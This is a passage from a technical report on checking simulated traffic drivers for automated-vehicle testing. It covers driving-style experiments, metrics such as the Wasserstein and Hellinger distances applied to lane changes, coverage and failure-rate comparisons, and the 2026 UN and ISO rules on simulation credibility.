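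The high scores for cautious and aggressive driving show that the simulated drivers fit five people's idea of those styles, but not that they are as cautious or aggressive as real drivers. If the programs learned that aggressive drivers are fast, a simulated driver who was far too fast would still count as a perfect match, and can be easier to classify than a real one. The published distributions give a little evidence of realism, but the team highlights the best of twelve results, a Wasserstein distance of 0.007 between real and simulated average acceleration for fatigued drivers.

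A more basic weakness is that the five people had to guess the labels for fatigue and distraction, because a trajectory shows how a car moved but not whether its driver was tired or looking at a phone.

### Other experiments disagree about which style is hardest

Two other experiments varied the style of background traffic. In *Apollo World*, researchers at Baidu made simulated drivers more or less likely to choose fast, sharp or dangerous movements. In an offline evaluation on scenes with dense traffic, the rate of collisions with the tested vehicle was 2.1% with the most conservative drivers, 3.8% with the default ones and 15.6% with the most aggressive. This trend agrees with HDSim's results, but it is partly built into the style setting, which adjusts, among other things, how close a driver comes to the tested vehicle, in distance or in TTC.

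By contrast, cautious traffic was the hardest for the tested programs in the experiment by Distelzweig and colleagues. Hesitant drivers blocked the way, and the programs also caused the most collisions there. On the difficult scenes, one learned program was at fault in a collision in 35.7% of runs among cautious drivers and 17.9% among aggressive ones. For a simple program based on the IDM, the figures were 11.1% and 6.9%.

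The definitions of the driving styles may explain this. Distelzweig and colleagues' cautious drivers lose reward whenever they exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h) or their TTC to the vehicle ahead falls below 8 seconds. The limits for aggressive drivers are 45 m/s and 1 second. On the difficult scenes, the aggressive drivers were much closer to the recorded paths, with an average error of 5.4 metres compared with 14.1 metres for the cautious drivers, partly because the aggressive drivers' speeds were more like those of real traffic. "Aggressive" driving in this simulator is therefore nearer to ordinary driving, and "cautious" driving is unusually slow. Anyone who reports that a vehicle passed a test with aggressive traffic needs to state how those drivers behave.

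The same experiment also included a mix of the three styles. On the difficult scenes, every program's score in the mix fell between its scores in cautious and aggressive traffic, and was at most about 2.5 points below its average for the three styles separately. These averages are much less noisy than HDSim's because there were 1,000 scenes for each kind of traffic. Mixing styles did not appear to make traffic easier, as it did for InterFuser, or much harder.

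### Driving styles in motorway lane changes

HDSim's scores cover whole routes through a town, including junctions, turns and traffic lights. They don't separate cut-ins from other encounters, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain on a motorway.

Several studies from 2026 come close to filling this gap, but each does something different. Bi (2026) varies driving style only in motorway lane changes, using a language model to turn spoken preferences, such as a wish to hurry, into settings for a driving program. However, it varies the style of the automated vehicle rather than that of the surrounding traffic.

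*Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) gives every human-driven vehicle a conservative, normal or aggressive profile at the start of each run. The profile sets both its IDM and its MOBIL parameters. When changing lane, conservative drivers will force a new follower to brake at up to 2 m/s², and aggressive drivers at up to 5 m/s². Each profile fixes all the settings together, so a driver who follows closely also accepts short gaps when changing lane. Drawing each setting independently at random would lose this link. The mix of profiles is used to train a lane-change policy that copes with varied drivers, rather than to measure how driving styles affect a test.

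People driving on request could provide better evidence of what each style looks like. In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) had 15 people drive routes in CARLA three times each, once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively. Their driving program looks up how people given the chosen instruction handled similar situations and uses those examples to plan its path. Its average speed rose by 19.8% from the conservative to the aggressive style. People who act aggressively on request may differ from those who drive that way every day, but the recordings at least base each style on human driving, which HDSim's distortions do not. So far, Srewa and colleagues have evaluated each simulated driver only on its own, not in a group used as traffic to test another vehicle.

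## Checking generated lane changes for realism and coverage

Each team described so far checked its simulated drivers differently, so nobody can rank the systems by their published results. The table lists the main checks and one weakness of each that matters for testing.

| System | What the check compares | Data | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO and learned simulators | How probable the real next eight seconds are in the simulator | Waymo's recordings | Which gaps drivers accept |
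| Yan and colleagues' traffic | Distributions of speed and of gap, separately | Driving in Michigan | Wrong pairings of speed and gap |
| De Gelder and colleagues' cut-ins | Whole trajectories, with starting speed and distance | 289 cut-ins, a fifth of them held back | Errors in the rarest cut-ins |
| Autoencoder and three adversarial networks | Distances between generated and recorded paths | More than 8,000 cut-ins, including the training examples | The gap to the tested vehicle, which the models don't generate |
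| Transfusor | Share of recorded paths that a generated path matches, and the reverse | The highD lane changes in its training data | Copying, and how abruptly a car moves sideways |
| Networks based on SeqGAN | Average probability of the generated paths in real traffic, as estimated by a model | A few hundred short lane changes | Missing kinds of behaviour |
| HAD-Gen | Distributions of speed, headway, inverse TTC and minimum distance | Recordings from one motorway site | Errors specific to lane changes |
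| HDSim | Whether a classifier recognises each simulated style | 3,901 trajectories with labels from five people | Styles that are too extreme |

Most of these checks measure how far apart two collections of lane changes are, and the result depends on which distance the researchers choose.

### Three distances between histograms

Suppose a researcher sorts recorded lane changes by duration into four groups, centred on 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds. Two hypothetical generators produce no 3-second lane changes. Generator A produces extra 5-second ones instead, and generator B produces extra 9-second ones.

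| Duration | Recorded | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 s | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 7 s | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 9 s | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Let p be the recorded share in a group and q the generated share. The Hellinger distance is

H = √(1 − Σ√(pq))

For generator A, the sum is 0 + √(0.3 × 0.4) + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.946, so H = √0.054 = 0.23.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q). That divergence is infinite here, because q is zero in a group where p is not. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids the problem by comparing each histogram with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

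JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For generator A, the two sums are 0.033 and 0.077, so JS is 0.055. The distance is the square root of 0.055, which is also 0.23. Like the Hellinger distance, it ranges from 0 to 1.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which durations must change to turn one histogram into the other. For generator A, 10% of the durations must change by 2 seconds, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 seconds. For generator B, 10% must change by 6 seconds, so the distance is 0.6 seconds.

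Generator B has exactly the same Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon distances as generator A. Both formulas compare the histograms group by group and ignore how far apart the groups are. Only the Wasserstein distance reflects that generator B has replaced the most abrupt lane changes with the slowest ones.

A generator can have a small Wasserstein distance and still have a serious fault. If a generator made every lane change 0.2 seconds too long, its distance would be 0.2 seconds, the same as generator A's. The extra 0.2 seconds would hardly affect a test, but generator A never produces the lane changes that give the tested vehicle the least warning. Researchers can detect this fault by also reporting the tail of the distribution, for example the share of lane changes that take less than 4 seconds.

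Random sampling increases all these distances. Two samples of 50 real lane changes from the same traffic would typically have a Hellinger distance of about 0.12 when sorted into four groups, and about 0.2 when sorted into ten. A generator's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance between two sets of recordings, which Demetriou and colleagues reported for their cut-ins.

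### Right speeds and gaps in the wrong combinations

A generator can reproduce the distributions of speeds and gaps exactly and still pair speeds with the wrong gaps. In this invented example, the tested vehicle travels at 30 m/s and each row describes half of the cut-ins in its set.

| Set | Speed of the car cutting in | Gap | TTC | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 29 m/s | 10 m | 10 s | 0.05 m/s² |
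| Recorded | 20 m/s | 50 m | 5 s | 1 m/s² |
| Generated | 29 m/s | 50 m | 50 s | 0.01 m/s² |
| Generated | 20 m/s | 10 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² |

The recorded and generated sets contain the same speeds and the same gaps, so all three distances are zero when speed and gap are compared separately. But the recorded drivers pull in close only when they are nearly as fast as the tested vehicle. Half of the generated cut-ins require firm braking, while none of the recorded ones do. The opposite error is just as easy to make and would turn dangerous traffic into harmless traffic.

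Measuring the distance between whole cut-ins exposes the fault. In this example, the standard deviation is 4.5 m/s for speed and 20 metres for gap. If the researcher divides each quantity by its standard deviation, every generated cut-in is 2 units from the nearest recorded one, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 instead of 0. Comparing TTC as well as speed and gap would also expose the fault here.

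De Gelder and colleagues raised this objection in 2022. They reviewed earlier scenario generators and found only one whose makers had compared its output with recorded traffic, and that comparison treated speeds and distances separately.

### How a pooled match can hide a missing style

Comparing all drivers together can hide the loss of one kind of driver. Suppose that 90% of real drivers are calm and leave a short gap in 10% of their cut-ins in dense traffic, but never in light traffic. The other 10% are pushy and leave a short gap in half of their cut-ins, whether traffic is dense or light. Half of all cut-ins happen in dense traffic. A generator with no pushy drivers could still match the overall share of short gaps if its calm drivers leave them too often in dense traffic.

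| Share of cut-ins with a short gap | Dense traffic | Light traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, calm and pushy drivers | 14% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Generated, calm drivers only | 19% | 0% | 9.5% |

Although the pooled figures agree exactly, a tested vehicle on a quiet road would never meet a short gap in the simulation, while in reality it would meet one in every 20 cut-ins. Its software might therefore be less prepared for a sharp cut-in on a quiet road than in a queue.

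Comparing the two kinds of traffic separately would reveal the fault in this generator, but detecting some other faults requires data on individual drivers. If every simulated driver were calm in one cut-in and pushy in the next, all three columns could still match, as long as each behavior had the right frequency in each kind of traffic. Only repeated observations of the same people would show that real drivers are more consistent.

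The average duration of lane changes is a poor measure of how much drivers vary. In recordings by Lüttner and colleagues, the three drivers of an instrumented car took almost exactly as long to change lane, on average, as the many drivers filmed from the air. A generator that imitated only those three could therefore have passed a check on mean duration. Yet the team left the three drivers out of its analysis of dangerous lane changes to avoid bias, because the aerial recordings contained a wider range of drivers and vehicles.

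### Why copying scores well

The easiest way to get a good realism score is to replay the training data. Every copied lane change is possible, with a speed and gap that occurred together in the recordings. Each driving style appears in the same proportion as in the recordings, and the distance between the copies and the training data is close to zero.

Comparing generated lane changes with held-back recordings can miss a generator that merely copies its training data. The held-back recordings come from the same traffic as the training data, so the copies resemble them about as closely as good new examples would. But copies give the tester no new situations. If the training data contain 231 cut-ins, the tested vehicle encounters the same 231 however long the simulation runs.

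The representativeness metric proposed by de Gelder and colleagues therefore adds a penalty for staying closer to the training data than to the held-back data:

score = W(held-back, generated) + β × [W(held-back, generated) − W(training, generated)]

W is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of cut-ins, β is 0.25, and a lower score is better. Suppose two generators are both 0.80 from the held-back data. The first copies its training data and is 0.10 from that data, while the second is 0.65 from its training data. The first scores 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.975, and the second scores 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.84.

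The team found a similar difference with real data, using 1,150 recorded events in which the vehicle ahead braked. Copies of the training events scored 0.97 and events from the team's generator scored 0.84, although the two sets were about equally far from the held-back events. Each score is the median over 200 splits into training and held-back data, which reduces the effect of chance. The team also showed that the score with the penalty follows the true distance between the distributions more closely than the plain Wasserstein distance does.

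To calculate W for cut-ins, the team divides each quantity by its standard deviation and gives the 50 moments of the path smaller weights, so that the whole speed curve and the whole sideways path count only as much as a single number such as the duration or the starting distance between the vehicles. This is a reasonable default, but it does not reflect danger, because a 10-metre error in the starting distance counts the same whether it changes the distance from 80 metres to 70 or from 15 to 5.

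The small number of recordings also limits the metric, because each split held back only 58 cut-ins. If 2% of real cut-ins are dangerous, 31% of such held-back sets contain no dangerous ones. A generator that never produced dangerous cut-ins would not worsen its score on those sets, and would worsen it very little on the others.

### Coverage of recordings and coverage of situations

Coverage can mean the share of recorded lane changes that a generator can reproduce, as in Transfusor's c1. A generator can reach 100% on this measure without producing anything new, and if the recordings contain no reckless drivers, the measure doesn't test whether the generator can reproduce reckless driving.

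Testers can measure coverage of possible situations without recorded driving data. They list the quantities that define a situation, choose a range for each and check how much of the resulting space the tests reach. For a cut-in, the quantities might be the other car's speed, the gap, the closing speed, the duration of the lane change and the distance to the vehicle behind.

The simplest approach is a grid. With five values for each of these five quantities, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and with ten values there are 100,000. Lüttner and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 steps when varying a recorded scenario, because smaller steps produce nearly identical runs. A grid can still miss a fault between two of its values. If the tested vehicle hesitates only at time gaps near 2 seconds, a grid that jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds won't reveal the hesitation.

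Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs because it covers every pair of values, such as each gap with each closing speed, rather than every full combination. Five quantities form ten pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 250 to cover. One test covers ten of them, and 25 well-chosen tests are enough for all 250. But any three quantities have 125 combinations, and 25 tests can cover at most 20% of them. A vehicle that fails only when the gap is short, the closing speed is high and another car is close behind could easily pass all 25 tests.

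Driving style counts towards coverage only if the tester includes it as one of the quantities. Otherwise, a tester can report 100% coverage even if every simulated driver has the same style. Adding three styles triples the full grid to 9,375 combinations, though 25 tests can still cover every pair of values. The style label must also change behaviour that the other quantities don't already set, such as whether a car abandons its lane change when the tested vehicle accelerates.

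Neither a grid nor a set of pairs gives a failure rate, because both treat common and rare situations alike. The failure rate in traffic is

failure rate = Σ (probability of a situation × share of its runs that fail)

Suppose vehicle A always fails in ten cells of the grid, each containing one real cut-in in 10 million, and vehicle B always fails in a single cell containing one in 1,000. Vehicle A fails in ten times as many cells, but vehicle B would fail 1,000 times as often on the road. Zhao and colleagues' importance sampling gives a rate because it keeps track of these probabilities. De Gelder and colleagues criticise generators that lack them because nobody can use the results to estimate how a vehicle will perform on the road.

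Both kinds of coverage are useful because a grid can expose a fault in a situation that nobody has filmed, and probabilities from recordings help engineers judge how urgent the fault is. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard on evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases, addresses frequency, criticality and complexity as criteria, along with coverage of requirements and of a vehicle's operating conditions.

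### Physical limits

One check that needs no recordings is whether a car's tyres could provide the sideways acceleration a lane change requires. If a car travels straight at the start and end and moves sideways by a distance w in time D, its sideways acceleration must at some point reach at least 4w/D², whatever path it takes. Moving over by 3.5 metres in one second requires at least 14 m/s², but tyres on a dry road provide only about 10 m/s². The one-second lane changes in Yan and colleagues' traffic would therefore all fail this check.

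Limits based on what drivers normally do are harder to apply. Lüttner and colleagues class any forward or sideways acceleration above 8 m/s² as critical, and few of their recorded lane changes reached the critical range on any measure except headway. But drivers sometimes exceed such limits, as some did in Mammen and colleagues' recordings, so a generator should sometimes exceed them too. A generator that never did would pass a simple filter but make the test too easy. It is better to reject only impossible movements and check that unusual ones are about as common as in the recordings, after allowing for measurement errors.

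### Drivers held out of training

Researchers usually hold back randomly chosen lane changes for testing, rather than all the data from some participants. De Gelder and colleagues did this with cut-ins recorded on the drives of 20 participants. Cut-ins from the same drive, which share the participant's typical speed and that day's traffic, could therefore end up in both the training and the held-back data. This probably makes the held-back cut-ins easier to match than cut-ins from a new driver on another road.

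To find out whether a generator captures lasting differences between people, researchers need many lane changes from each person. Lee and colleagues' 16 commuters made about 540 each. A test could then have four steps:

1. Train the generator on some of the drivers.
2. Give it half of the lane changes made by a driver who was not in the training data.
3. Generate more lane changes for that driver and compare them with the other half.
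4. Repeat the comparison with a generator that treats all drivers alike.

If the first generator is no closer to the driver's real behaviour than the second, its driver settings add nothing useful. The number of drivers matters more here than the number of lane changes. If 10% of drivers have a certain style, a group of four held-out drivers has a 66% chance of including none of them, while a group of 40 has a 1.5% chance.

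Generative models also tend to be weakest on rare drivers. Song and colleagues, who surveyed 91 studies, list limited generalisation to underrepresented data as a common problem.

### Reactions in closed loop

A recording can't show what a driver would have done if the vehicle behind had been closer. Researchers can instead compare groups of similar situations. Suppose that among recorded drivers who had begun to drift towards the next lane, 30% turned back when the vehicle behind accelerated and 5% did so when it held its speed. Simulated drivers should show a similar difference. If 15% of them turn back in both cases, the overall share may still match the recordings, even though the simulated drivers don't respond to the vehicle behind accelerating.

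Runs also need to be long enough for errors to build up. For example, RADE's roundabout traffic crashed far too often, even though the distances between its vehicles looked right. Checking individual moments can miss this because a crash takes up only a small part of a run.

### Do the same tests fail?

The most direct check is to run the same driving software against recorded and generated lane changes and compare the failures. A difference between the two sets may not matter for that software if it doesn't affect the results, but one that does affect them matters even when the distribution distance between the sets is small.

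*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* made this comparison for simplified versions of highD cut-ins, with models of a careful driver as the tested vehicle. Four or five learned coefficients per cut-in generally reproduced the outcomes best, but three had scored best on the representativeness metric. The generator with the best realism score may therefore not be the one that best reproduces test outcomes. The extra coefficients evidently carried details that affected the outcomes, even though including them had worsened the overall distance. The two experiments used different recordings, which may explain part of the disagreement. The study also only partly tests the generators described here, because it simplified recorded cut-ins one by one instead of generating new ones.

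If a researcher recreates 1,000 recorded cut-ins with a generator and runs a vehicle through both versions, two figures that seem natural for comparing them can mislead.

| | Generated version fails | Generated version passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded version fails** | 8 | 12 |
| **Recorded version passes** | 12 | 968 |

The generator misses 12 of the 20 real failures and adds 12 false ones, even though the failure rate is 2% in both sets and the two versions agree in 97.6% of cases. A generator that made every cut-in harmless would miss all 20 real failures but agree in 98% of cases. Researchers should therefore report how many of the real failures also occur with the generated version, and how many of the generated failures also occur with the real one.

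When the generator draws new cut-ins, there are no pairs, so researchers can only compare failure rates and the kinds of failure. They need about 1,100 cut-ins in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 4% and 2%. Real cut-ins usually cause failures less often than that, so the researchers who used highD had to shorten the starting headways. Comparing how hard the tested vehicle had to brake would use information from every run and need fewer cut-ins.

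Agreement for one automated vehicle doesn't guarantee agreement for another. If the software reacts only when a car crosses the lane marking, the car's earlier path doesn't affect the result, so a generator with unrealistic early movements could pass. The same generator could fail with software that responds to sideways drift. Researchers would need to repeat the check with several driving programs and with each driving style separately.

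### What the 2026 rules ask of simulation

Regulators have begun to require evidence that simulated tests are trustworthy. EU approval rules already oblige manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use, as Song and colleagues note. Two UN texts from 2026 extend the idea to more countries:

- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. According to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted it on 24 June 2026. Each country then decides whether to put it into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.
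- UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027.

Neither text is built around a fixed list of driving tests. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, finds no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation.

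Simulation is one of three sources of evidence, alongside test tracks and real roads. Under the draft that Sidley describes, simulation tools must be credible, and manufacturers must understand the tools' limits. Authorities would judge whether the tools are suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The draft would allow checks like those above, but the manufacturer would have to choose and defend them.

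Regulation No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, has the most specific wording on coverage. Manufacturers must describe how they identify and generate scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. They must also explain how their selection gives "reasonable coverage" of the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. Assessors then consider the results from simulation, tracks and roads together. Coverage can refer both to the test scenarios and to the abilities the vehicle demonstrated in them. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding. The quoted passages set no numerical threshold, so two manufacturers could choose quite different grids and targets.

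### The standard for test environments

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a common method for judging the simulation itself. The International Organization for Standardization published it in autumn 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The method covers how the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

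For a lane-change generator, performance would presumably include the distances and outcome checks described above. Development would include where the recordings came from and whether the team kept held-back data separate. Use would include whether the generator suits the test. Transfusor's paths, for instance, might be good enough to check whether software detects a cut-in, but they can't show how a driver responds to the tested vehicle. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

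### Do the rules require varied drivers?

The passages of Regulation No. 185 that Foretellix quotes refer to scenarios, situations, conditions and events, but not to a mix of drivers. The three levels of the ISO standard, as Highways News describes them, do not single out driver behaviour either. Under that wording, a manufacturer could report good coverage of speeds and gaps while using one driver model for every background vehicle.

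The proposed guidance to accompany the rule comes closer to requiring variety, though it would not be part of the rule itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the European Commission's April 2026 proposal on what makes tests representative. Under the proposal, tests should capture a sufficiently broad range of other road users' real behaviour and characteristics relevant to the conditions in which the system operates. That could support a demand for cautious, hurried and distracted background drivers. However, the proposal also asks manufacturers to justify their number of participants, so its drafters may have been thinking mainly of tests with real people.

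Another proposal from the same month, by the engineering association SAE, would let assessors ask for situations that are missing from a manufacturer's evidence. They could also vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges of tests the manufacturer has already run, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An assessor could shorten the gaps or, if the simulator allows it, change the drivers to see whether the vehicle still passes.

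The UN groups are planning a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028. An October 2026 overview by the Commission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies testing questions that the first versions of the rules did not address.
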